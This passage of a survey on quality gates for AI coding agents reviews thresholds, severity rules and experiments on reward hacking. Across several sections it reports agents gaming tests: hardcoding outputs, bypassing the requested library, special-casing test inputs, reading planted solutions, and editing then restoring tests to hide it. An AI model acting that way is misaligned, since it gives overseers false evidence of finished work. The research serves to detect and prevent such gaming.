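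This example assumes that the judge takes 10 points off a translation that is perfect except for one statement whose meaning is reversed. It also assumes a pass threshold of 80, since the benchmark only reports scores.

| Rule | How it decides | Outcome |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Weighted average | Adds up the points | 90, a pass |
| All must pass | Requires a minimum in every category | A fail, if the minimum for meaning is above 25 |
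| Veto | Rejects any work with a named fault | A fail |
| Ceiling | Caps the total when a named fault occurs | 45, a fail |

Averaging lets a high score in one area offset a serious fault in another. A ceiling on the total score prevents that and still leaves a number for comparing attempts. The ceilings for PDF translation are 35 if at least a quarter of the content is missing or untranslated, 40 for repeated corruption of formulas or values, 45 for a material reversal of meaning, and 75 if the alignment and viewer files are missing. The lowest ceiling that applies limits the total. In a pass-or-fail gate, a ceiling below the threshold has the same effect as a veto. With a threshold of 70, a translation without its alignment and viewer files could still pass because its ceiling is 75.

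Wang and colleagues also counted how often these rules affected scores. Of 270 recorded runs on held-out cases in tasks that started from scratch, 157 scored zero at a hard gate, mostly because the program crashed or timed out. The judge graded the other 113. Of these, 33 triggered a ceiling, which lowered the final score in 15 runs; the other 18 had already scored no higher than the ceiling.

Another of their tasks, which extends the coding agent OpenHands, caps scores within each category. In one case the delivered agent achieved none of five required outcomes, so the caps limited its total to 10 out of 100. It scored 4, including 2 points for honestly reporting that it was blocked.

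The share of tests that pass is an average too. Yang and colleagues accepted a project only if it passed every hidden test. Of the 121 projects they rejected because of these tests, 95 had passed at least 90% of the tests and 80 had passed at least 95%. A 95% threshold would have raised the number of accepted projects from 134 to 214, and 37% of the 214 would have broken at least one tested requirement. Whether that is tolerable depends on which requirements they broke, which can't be determined from the percentage.

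An any-of rule is weaker than all of these because incorrect work has to pass only one check. The sample code in OrchestKit's *Quality Gates*, part of an add-on for Claude Code, blocks completion unless either the tests or the build succeeded, so a program that compiles but fails all its tests would pass.

### Severity rules in working gates

SonarQube, a widely used static-analysis server, has a built-in gate for code that agents write or change. According to Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI*, the gate in version 2026.4 sets six conditions, all on new code:

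- no reliability issue of severity Low or higher;
- no security issue of severity Low or higher;
- no maintainability issue of severity Medium or higher;
- no dependency risk of severity Low or higher;
- test coverage of at least 80%;
- duplicated code of at most 3%.

The severity cut-offs follow the cost rule, since even a minor bug blocks while a minor readability problem doesn't. The dependency condition covers risks from outside packages, and SonarQube skips it for customers without the Advanced Security subscription. Sonar describes an older standard, "Sonar way for AI Code", as legacy and says the new one balances protection and speed. Sonar gives no error rates, so the 80% and 3% thresholds are best treated as conventions.

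Bernstein labels each check as required or optional, and only a failed required check blocks a merge. By default, it runs a linter and two scans for sensitive data. Tests, type checks, coverage and mutation testing start switched off, so labeling them "required" has no effect until someone turns them on.

It also sends a model judge's verdict to a person when the judge's confidence is below 0.7. The documentation provides no calibration for this confidence score. If the score were a calibrated probability that the work is right, and the only alternative to accepting the work were rejecting it, a threshold of 0.7 would suit a team for which a false accept is 2.3 times as harmful as a false reject.

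A separate alert appears when more than 30% of completed tasks show no sign of verification, once at least three tasks are complete. Bernstein's *Verification tracking* counts a task as verified if tests ran, quality gates ran or completion signals were checked, whatever the results. A team whose tests all fail would therefore never see the alert. The alert can also trigger too easily when few tasks are complete. If agents skip verification on one task in ten, the first three tasks will set it off 27% of the time. The page suggests thresholds from 10% for release branches to 70% for a quiet signal, and describes them only as patterns its developers have seen work.

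Severity rules have an obvious weakness if the coding agent assigns the labels. When "critical" blocks and "warning" doesn't, the easiest way to pass is to call a critical fault a warning. An agent might also do this in good faith, because the reasoning that produced the fault makes it seem minor. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents mislabel faults this way, so the case for guarding against it rests on the theory of adversarial Goodhart.

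One safeguard is to base the severity label on a written rule. Cloudflare's AI reviewer checks changes against engineering standards that distinguish SHOULD from MUST. Findings are advisory while a standard is approved but not yet enforced. Once the company enforces it, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the change if it breaks a MUST rule. The reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations, and almost 16,000 of them (about 7%) held up approval.

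Severity rules still require judgment. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised reviewers that label findings critical, warning or suggestion, and a coordinating model that can change the labels or drop findings. It helps that the coordinator didn't write the code, but a team should still log every downgrade and have a person read a sample. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a file named `REVIEW.md` defines which findings are Important and which are Nits. Findings don't block a pull request by themselves. A team can build a gate on the published severity counts, but it would then need to stop the coding agent from editing `REVIEW.md`.

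### Which review comments should block

Automated reviewers produce so many doubtful comments that blocking on all of them would be hard to justify. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared model-written comments with 1,505 reference comments. Its own system had a precision of 25–38% and a recall (the share of reference comments found) of 12–20%. Two Claude Code configurations had a higher recall, 23–29%, but a precision of 7–8%, or about twelve unmatched comments for each match. Some unmatched comments may point to real problems missing from the reference set, so true precision is probably higher.

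*BitsAI-CR* (2025) prioritizes precision because developers who get many comments tend to ignore them all. An agent that has to pass a gate must instead change the code or dispute the comment, so a false alarm may lead it to change code that worked.

*SWR-Bench* (2025) recommends requiring fixes for functional defects and making maintainability suggestions optional, since models detect functional problems more reliably. This is a sensible starting rule, and unlike most severity schemes, it is based on measured detection rates. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, scores reviewers by weighting critical findings 4, high 2, medium 1 and low 0.5. Those weights are a convention, and a gate that used them would treat eight low-severity findings as equal to one critical finding.

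### New code, coverage and mutation score

A rule for the whole codebase can make a gate useless on an old project. If existing code has 40% coverage, an 80% requirement would block a correct one-line fix or push the agent into rewriting files that nobody asked it to touch. Rules for new code avoid this. AutoCommenter's developers filtered out comments on lines the author hadn't changed, because people seldom act on them. Those would have made up 80% of its comments.

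Even with this restriction, all tests of existing behaviour have to run, because a change can break old code without editing it. Percentages are unstable on small changes. Two untested lines in a five-line change bring its coverage down to 60%, so a percentage rule should apply only to changes above a minimum size.

Even full coverage doesn't show that the tests would detect a fault. For example, a test for a function that discounts orders above 100 might call it with 50 and 150 but never check the results. Coverage would be 100%, but the test would still pass if the discount were ten times too large.

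Mutation testing detects this gap. A tool makes many slightly changed copies of the code, called mutants, for example by replacing "above 100" with "at least 100" or removing the discount. It runs the tests on each mutant and reports the mutation score, which is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. For the test without comparisons, the score is probably zero. The procedure is the same as an audit with broken work. If the mutants resembled the agent's real mistakes, one minus the mutation score would estimate b.

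Mutation testing is slow. With 500 mutants and a ten-second test suite, one run takes about 83 minutes, which is a good reason to mutate only the changed lines. A threshold of 100% may be impossible to meet, because some mutants behave exactly like the original and no test can catch them. Bad tests can also score well. If an agent copies the function's current outputs into its tests, they will catch most mutants, but if the function is wrong, they will fail when someone fixes it.

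### Studies that vary a threshold

Few studies change a threshold and measure the effect, and no one seems to have done this for a severity cut-off that controls when a coding agent may stop. The available results differ widely.

*CheckerBench* (2026) tests agents on writing static-analysis checkers and accepts a checker only if few enough of its alerts are false. Raising the permitted share of false alerts from 10% to 50% increased the acceptance rate only from 32.05% to 32.83%, across 21 configurations that each attempted 300 tasks. The other acceptance criteria evidently caused almost all the rejections.

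*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) shows the opposite case. A model scored the quality of about 170,000 code review comments, and the researchers tried several cut-offs. About 95% of the comments passed at a cut-off of either 4 or 5, but only 54% passed at 6, 28% at 7 and 13% at 8. The largest drop came between 5 and 6, which removed about 40% of the comments.

Both studies measure how much passes, but not which cut-off is right. Their results do suggest an easy first step in setting a threshold, which is to score a hundred past changes and count how many are within a point of the proposed value. If hardly any are, the exact number matters little. If many are, those are the changes to label by hand, because they will determine whether the threshold meets the cost rule.

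## Experiments in which the work passes but misses the request

An agent can pass every check without altering any of them and still deliver something other than what the requester wanted. To detect this, researchers have to inspect the delivered code or run tests that the agent never saw.

### A library that the tests never ran

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) of Microsoft gave two coding agents a working data table written with React, a toolkit for building web pages, and asked them to rebuild it with Angular, a competing toolkit. The task file required a reusable library of standalone parts that other developers could combine in their own pages. Both agents ran in Copilot CLI, one on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5.

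The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking that the rows change order. To run them, an agent also has to build a demo page that displays the table. If the work is done properly, the demo page calls the library, which does the sorting.

Each agent did three runs under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in all. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests and decided for itself when it was finished. In the other two, it could run the tests without limit and see each test's name and result, but never the test code. One of these two conditions used a cautious prompt, which described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The other used a looser prompt, which dropped that phrase and some other guidance and told the agent to finish once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

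A score can't show whether the library or the demo page handled a feature, so the researchers also audited the code behind four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column below counts the features that the demo page handled by itself in each run.

| Agent | Condition | Scores out of 222 | Features handled outside the library |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
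| Claude | Tests, cautious prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Tests, looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT | Tests, cautious prompt | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT | Tests, looser prompt | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that missed 33 to 74 of the required behaviours. They had checked their work with unit tests, which call single pieces of code and don't operate the table in a browser. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided against it because the unit tests covered the logic. The library from that run scored 189, the highest of the six.

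With the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, the demo page handled one or more features that belonged in the library, for a total of 20 features. For 12 of them, the library contained code for the feature, but the demo page used its own copy. For the other eight, the library had no working code. One GPT run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library, and scored 221.

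To confirm that the bypassed code was not being used, the researchers replaced library functions with versions that do nothing and reran the tests. They compared two runs that had both scored 222 and passed all 29 resizing tests. Disabling the resize function in Claude's library broke 12 of those tests. Disabling the one in GPT's library broke none, because the demo page never called it. Disabling each of the 12 bypassed features likewise broke no tests. In two further controls, where the demo page used the library, disabling the navigation code broke 15 of 34 tests in one and 7 of 34 in the other.

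The ablation shows that the 222 tests give no evidence about whether the bypassed code works. That is a problem for a requester who wanted the library and has no use for the demo.

The zeros for the runs without tests somewhat overstate the contrast. The agents in those runs delivered no demo page that the tests could drive, so the researchers wrote one for each library. These pages called the library, which ruled out a bypass. One of Claude's three libraries also had no code for arrow-key navigation, although the audit records no fault there. It is fairer to compare what the libraries contained. All six libraries built without tests supported selection, sorting and resizing, while three of the deliveries built with tests lacked at least one of these.

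Runs with tests also left out other work that the tests didn't measure, even when they still produced the library. All of Claude's runs without tests included a packaging file for publishing the library, ten or eleven files of unit tests, and strict type checking. None of its six runs with tests included the packaging file or any unit tests of its own, and only one used strict type checking.

### The prompt, the model and the size of the sample

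All three Claude runs under the cautious prompt put the work in the library, but only one of three did under the looser prompt. The difference could be due to the prompt or to chance. If the prompt had no effect, the two runs that bypassed the library would both fall in the looser group one time in five. The two prompts also differ in several instructions.

GPT bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, regardless of the prompt. In its sixth run, it displayed the test command's help text once but never ran the suite, and it finished in about nine minutes with a genuine library that scored 161. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests, rather than just having access to them, triggers the bypass. One run is weak evidence for that, especially since GPT built no demo page in which a bypass could appear.

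Having the tests also changed how much work the agents did. Claude spent 17 to 27 minutes on a run without them. With them, it spent 65 to 221 minutes and ran the suite 35 to 114 times. The agents with tests also received the original React demo pages, so the tests may not account for the whole difference. The sample covers one task and two models in one harness. The paper claims to demonstrate a mechanism but does not establish how common it is.

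Whether this counts as gaming depends on the run. In one GPT run, the agent said it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which is explicit specification gaming. In other runs, the agent may have taken the quickest route to a page that responds to clicks. The final messages don't show which explanation is right. In the run that delivered one file and no library, the agent still listed sorting, selection and resizing as implemented, which was true of the demo page.

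The researchers also conclude more broadly that, unless asked, agents don't test a product the way its user would. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) gives a reason not to generalise this to all agents. It recorded how often agents ran the demo program they had written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%, and Gemini Flash in none. Both findings can be true, because running a script takes one command and is much easier than operating a page in a browser.

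### Visible scores and held-out scores

The bypass in the Microsoft study left the behaviour correct, but in SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, the behaviour is often wrong as well. Its visible tests cover single features, and its held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests try joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups one at a time, while a held-out test may use all three in a single query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference solution passes both suites. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, with reference solutions of about 1,500 to 110,000 lines and an average of 59 visible and 93 held-out tests per task.

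The largest gap between the visible and held-out pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. However, length leaves most of the variation in the gap unexplained (R² = 0.21).

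Stronger models had smaller gaps but almost the same visible scores as weaker models, so a gate that used only the visible tests could hardly have distinguished the two. Even the strongest models had some gap, and Claude Code's was 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies tested.

The most extreme case is a C compiler written by OpenAI's Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computes a fingerprint of the source code, looks up the matching output and produces a program that prints it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the candidate with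 the best visible score, so it kept the table and discarded the real compiler. That procedure was partly responsible for the result, because an agent that tries a shortcut once does limited damage unless something selects the shortcut.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't fit together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that a join had added.

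A compiler developed separately from SpecBench shows how a gap between visible and held-out test scores can arise under human supervision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in 186,000 lines of Rust, using a well-known collection of over 900 C programs as tests, and it passes them all. On SpecBench, it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function with two parameters. The collection used to develop it tests only whether valid programs run correctly.

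### A pass triggered by the wrong operation

A single test can also pass for a reason that has nothing to do with the requested fix. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced an example in Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django's commands print through a wrapper around an output stream. Streams often hold text back until a program calls `flush`, which sends it on. The bug was that calling `flush` on the wrapper had no effect on the stream underneath. The official test does four things in order:

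1. It writes "Working..." through the wrapper.
2. It calls `flush` on the wrapper.
3. It writes "OK".
4. It checks whether the underlying stream has received a flush.

Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, added a flush to the end of the wrapper's `write` method but left `flush` broken. Steps 1 and 3 now flush the stream, so the check in step 4 passes even though step 2 still does nothing. The patch also passed the additional official tests Gao had selected.

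To separate the two operations, Gao erased the record of earlier flushes just before step 2 and checked the record again just after it. Qwen's patch failed, while Django's own fix and a patch by another model, Devstral, passed. Qwen's patch also causes an error when an output object can write but has no `flush` method. Django previously accepted such objects.

The trace also exposed a weakness in the test. Gao expected Django's official fix to produce one flush but observed two. The second came from Python's clean-up, which flushes the wrapper when the program discards it, so the test passes with that fix even if someone deletes step 2. The test reliably detects the original bug, but it doesn't establish that an explicit `flush` works when the program needs it.

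This is one bug and one patch, which Qwen produced twice, and Gao makes no claim about how often this happens. Two other faulty repairs in the study would have been simpler to stop, because existing tests already detected the damage and a gate that ran each project's full suite would have blocked them. In pytest, a testing tool for Python, both models changed a check that accepted a warning category and its subtypes so that it accepted only the exact category. The patch passed the two tests named in the task, but code that requested a warning of any type no longer received the one that was present. In Django, a Qwen patch fixed the sorting of records by their primary key but broke the sorting of related records.

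### Code that deteriorates while tests grade its behaviour

Some faults don't change a program's output. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program and then extend it over three to eight rounds, each with a new specification. Only the code carried over between rounds. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 rounds in total, and its tests check only the program's external behaviour. The agents never saw the tests or their results.

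The researchers measured the code separately in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the extent to which complicated logic piles up in a few large functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function, and gives each function a mass:

> mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

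Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. If a program has one 100-line function of complexity 16 and ten 16-line functions of complexity 4, the large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together, so erosion is 0.5.

Over the course of a problem, erosion rose in 77% of the agents' projects and verbosity in 75.5%. In one project by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines in eight rounds, with almost identical blocks of code for each of seven options. The researchers also measured 473 open-source Python projects, where average erosion was 0.34, against 0.68 for the agents, and average verbosity was 0.19, against 0.44. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is rough, because agents add a feature to a young program in each round, while a human change may be a small correction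 to a mature one.

Because the agents never received test results, the study can't show that a gate makes code worse. Most of the code also failed at least one test, and even the best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests in only 14.8% of rounds. The study does show that code can deteriorate seriously in ways that behavioural tests don't measure. If a tangled program and a tidy one give the same outputs, any test of outputs gives them the same score. The average cost of a round more than doubled between the first round and the last. This may be partly because the code became harder to work with, but later specifications also require more.

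### Whether these are merely bad tests

The tests in the Microsoft study checked what the table does, but not which part of the delivery does it. They did not demand the wrong behaviour or reject good work. The original React table passes all 222 tests, and so did four Claude runs whose libraries did the work in all four features. In terms of the acceptance formula, a was at or near 1, and the problem lay entirely in b.

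The objection still has some force. The requester could have written a demo page in advance that uses only the library, though that would have meant settling more of the library's interface beforehand. One extra line in Django's test would have exposed the problem with the flush patch, and a few dozen invalid programs would have exposed the gap in the supervised compiler. These checks are all easy to specify once somebody has found the problem, but a requester has to write the gate before then, without knowing which property the agent will neglect.

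Agents sometimes neglect a property even when the request states it. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gave agents a bug to repair along with constraints that a code reviewer might impose, and tested the repair and the constraints separately. Four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these (34.3%) broke a constraint. Of GPT-5.5's 227 working repairs, 160 met the constraints.

### Held-out tests and larger suites

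Held-out tests work well against memorised answers. They completely exposed the false compiler, because its table of stored outputs had no entries for new programs. They help much less when they miss the same faults as the visible tests. In the Microsoft study, a second set of browser tests run on the same demo page would also have passed the bypassed libraries.

Withholding tests also has a drawback. The Microsoft runs without tests were in effect a trial of a fully held-out suite, and the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. If the gate returns held-out failures to the agent for repair, the agent can work towards those tests too, and they are no longer held out. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent use one suite freely and save a second for the merge decision, with a person reading the second suite's failures. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

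As another remedy, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the held-out suite unchanged. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The database result rests on only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points. The researchers explain the mixed results by saying that more tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked the feedback, and do little for one that can't do it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

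### Tests written by agents

Asking the agent to write its own tests takes less work, but the evidence that it works is weak. In *FeatureArc*, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. The figure was 24.5% for stages that followed a failed stage. Some hidden tests failed only because the agent's code didn't match the names or types the tests required, but these mismatches explain a small part of the failures.

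*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined a sample of 300 requests that agents had failed. The agents had run tests in nearly all of them, and 61.3% ended with a passing run followed by a claim of success. An independent recount put this at 56.3%. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often work that passes its tests is correct. But a gate requiring only a passing last run would have let through more than half of these failures.

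The tests that agents write are often weak. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) compared agents' tests with those of the projects' developers by planting faults in the code. The agent with the highest pass rate wrote a passing test in 82.8% of cases, but only 33.8% of cases had a passing test that caught every fault the developers' test caught. Lowering the requirement to 95% of those faults raised the figure to 53.9%. One agent's test caught only 10 of the 110 faults that the developers' test caught, because it built its data in its own code instead of loading the project's file.

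Sometimes an agent's check doesn't involve the bug. Gao found five cases in which an agent had tested a stand-in for part of the real system. The test scripts passed on the original faulty code, the agents' failed repairs and the official fix. Running each new test on the original code first, and requiring it to fail, would have caught all five.

Agents do better at finding gaps in a test suite that someone else wrote. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents received a programming-contest problem and one correct solution, then wrote tests meant to break programs that the contest's official tests had accepted. The list of verified faulty programs that Codex found has 589 entries. The method needs a correct solution for comparison, which a team commissioning new software usually lacks.

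### Structural checks and instructions

Structural audits can detect failures that more behavioural tests would miss. The script by Ma and colleagues searches for places where the demo page calls the library, and its verdicts agreed with the ablation's results in all 15 cases tested both ways. It needed information about how each agent had arranged its files, so it isn't ready to use as a general gate. An agent could also satisfy the script by calling a library function and ignoring the result. The ablation would catch that, since disabling the function would change nothing.

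Teams may already have tools that do much of this. An ablation is a coarse form of mutation testing that removes an entire function instead of changing one operator. Code coverage would probably have caught the 12 bypassed features, because the browser tests never ran the library's code for them. It would have missed the eight features for which the library had no working code, because there was nothing to cover. Those require a separate check that the promised parts exist.

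Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but their effects are uneven. Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a prompt that lists wasteful patterns to avoid. For GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The code started out cleaner but still deteriorated from round to round, except with GPT-5.4.

Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix an earlier experiment in which models reviewed their own history for signs of gaming. The agents were speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the program's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training run that used it. Without the review, 78.5% of attempts improved the visible score but not the hidden one. A review after every improvement in the visible score cut this to 59.1%. On a set of ten optimisation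 puzzles, the same review raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Individual models' results on the puzzles varied widely between trials, so the increase may be partly noise, but there is no sign that the review helped there.

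## Experiments on tampering with the check

An agent can also subvert the check itself by editing a test, writing code that recognises the test's inputs, or reading an answer it was not supposed to see. Researchers often count all three as "cheating" or "reward hacking", so any reported rate of cheating depends on which of these behaviours it includes.

### Tests that contradict the request

It is usually hard to prove that an agent didn't earn a pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no correct program can pass. The tasks are bugs from SWE-bench Verified and short programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with tests altered by a model. In "one-off" tasks, a test that expected 4 might now expect 5. In "conflicting" tasks, the original test stays and a new one demands a different answer for the same input. The agent is instructed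 to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass breaks the instructions.

In October 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Models cheated much less on the short LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised a test or changed how the program compares values.

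The researchers then varied the conditions. All the figures here are for conflicting tasks:

| What changed | Tasks | Model | Passed before | Passed after |
| :- | :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
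| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Even the loose prompts forbade editing the tests. The strict prompt also told the agent to stop and report a bad test, so the prohibition alone doesn't explain its effect. The option to stop had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the two OpenAI models.

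Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented edits, which helped most with models like Opus 4.1, but it did not stop special-casing.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All of these passes came from special-casing in one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%, and no model passed a conflicting task.

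Repeated failure doesn't seem to trigger the cheating. Across runs with and without a warning notice, Ghosh collected 55 passes that relied on a special case. In 16 of them, the agent wrote the special case before running any test. The number of consecutive failed test runs predicted cheating no better than chance.

### Solvable problems with the tests in reach

Most real tasks do have a correct solution, so *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each workspace contains the problem, a solution template, a file of visible tests with their answers, and the script that runs them. The agent can edit any of these files. The researchers hold back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

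They count hardcoding answers and changing the tests or the script as reward hacking. Their milder class of misaligned behaviour covers heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem, and deleting the test files after passing.

Nine of the problems are "ambiguous", meaning the tests reject some valid answers or contain errors. In results the team published in May 2026 for 2025 models, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine, Claude Code on three and Google's Gemini CLI on two. On the other 145 problems, Codex hardcoded answers on 0.7%, Claude Code on 2.1% and Gemini CLI on none. Claude Code also gave heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the 145.

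The team compared three ways of detecting such work:

- **Held-out tests.** Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed everything.
- **File-edit detection.** Only Gemini changed or deleted test files, and its solution was correct every time. The deletions looked like tidying up.
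- **Model judge.** On the 145 unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. People reviewed the flagged work but only spot-checked the rest, so some misses may have gone unnoticed.

Held-out tests did better as a completion gate than this comparison suggests. Four of the fourteen may have been honest attempts, but they were still wrong, so a gate should block them. No hardcoded answer to an unambiguous problem passed the held-out tests.

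Model judges have done well mainly on short programs. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86–89% of cheating on the short programs in LiveCodeBench but 42–65% on SWE-bench, where one judge accepted an agent's claim that it was preserving backward compatibility. In Ghosh's runs, which also used short programs, a model judge caught all 55 passes obtained by cheating, while a set of fixed rules caught 27.

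Comparing the files before and after a run can also miss tampering. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet edited a test, ran it, and then restored the original. Only a log of the agent's actions showed the edit. A final check that runs a clean copy of the tests would make such edits harmless.

### A planted answer and five levels of instruction

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) detects reward hacking without a judge. It takes 89 command-line tasks from an existing benchmark, Terminal Bench, and adds a folder with each task's reference solution and held-out tests. Monitoring software records every access to those files. The resulting rates are lower bounds on reward hacking, because an agent that exploits only other weaknesses counts as clean.

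Each model attempted every task under five levels of instruction. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files, as of August 2026.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
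| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column is the hardest to interpret. According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it. But the note's printed text only explains what the files are for, so an agent that opened them without further instruction broke no explicit rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

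For every model except Gemini, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and naming the kind of leak reduced it to below 6%. Gemini's rate rose under the general warning, and it was higher when the instruction named the folder than when it named the kind of file. Each task was run only once, so chance could explain both increases. GLM-5.2 reasoned that the narrowest instruction, which banned reading the files, might still allow running them.

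Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a designer rarely knows which weakness an agent will find. The four more compliant models still accessed the files in 12–25% of runs with that warning.

### Research agents with a scorer they can edit

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) gave 17 models one session on each of 38 tasks, with a target score to reach. The agents could read the scorer in their workspace and, on some tasks, edit it. An independent evaluator, which the agents couldn't reach, recomputed the result on data they never saw. The instructions neither permitted nor forbade gaming the scorer.

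In one task, the agent has to write the evaluation that certifies a model's performance, and the scorer accepts whatever figure that evaluation reports. An honest evaluation gives about 0.5, but the pass mark is 0.75. Every model that ran the task graded itself with its own evaluation, and the study lists this among the most frequent hacks. The fault is making the evaluation too lenient, since writing it was the assignment.

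The rate of reward hacking was 30.5% on the 20 open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on the 18 tasks that required a specific product, such as a faster encryption routine. All 17 models hacked at least three tasks. Huang and colleagues found that task structure explained much more of the variation than the choice of model did.

This tenfold difference can't be attributed to write access alone, because the research tasks also had looser scorers and some had pass marks above what honest work achieved. The researchers recommend keeping the metric outside the agent's control and recomputing important results independently. In a separate stress test, where agents were ordered to evade review, detailed feedback on rejected attempts led to more evasions than rejection without feedback.

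The hacking also started later than in the other experiments. In the 51 runs where the starting point could be identified, the median start was 71% of the way through the run. In the runs by Roth and colleagues with a general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. A weakness in a scorer may take longer to find than a planted folder or a contradictory test, which an agent can see as soon as it looks around.

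### Difficulty and impossible demands

The studies appear to conflict on whether agents cheat more on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form, while Roth and colleagues found more on harder tasks. Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) likewise found that models rarely searched for the official fix on easy tasks and did so mostly on the hardest ones. Nearly every model searched for the fix, even though Gui had removed every trace of it beforehand. The test used only 20 tasks, and some of the searches it counts, such as listing installed packages, can also be part of ordinary debugging.

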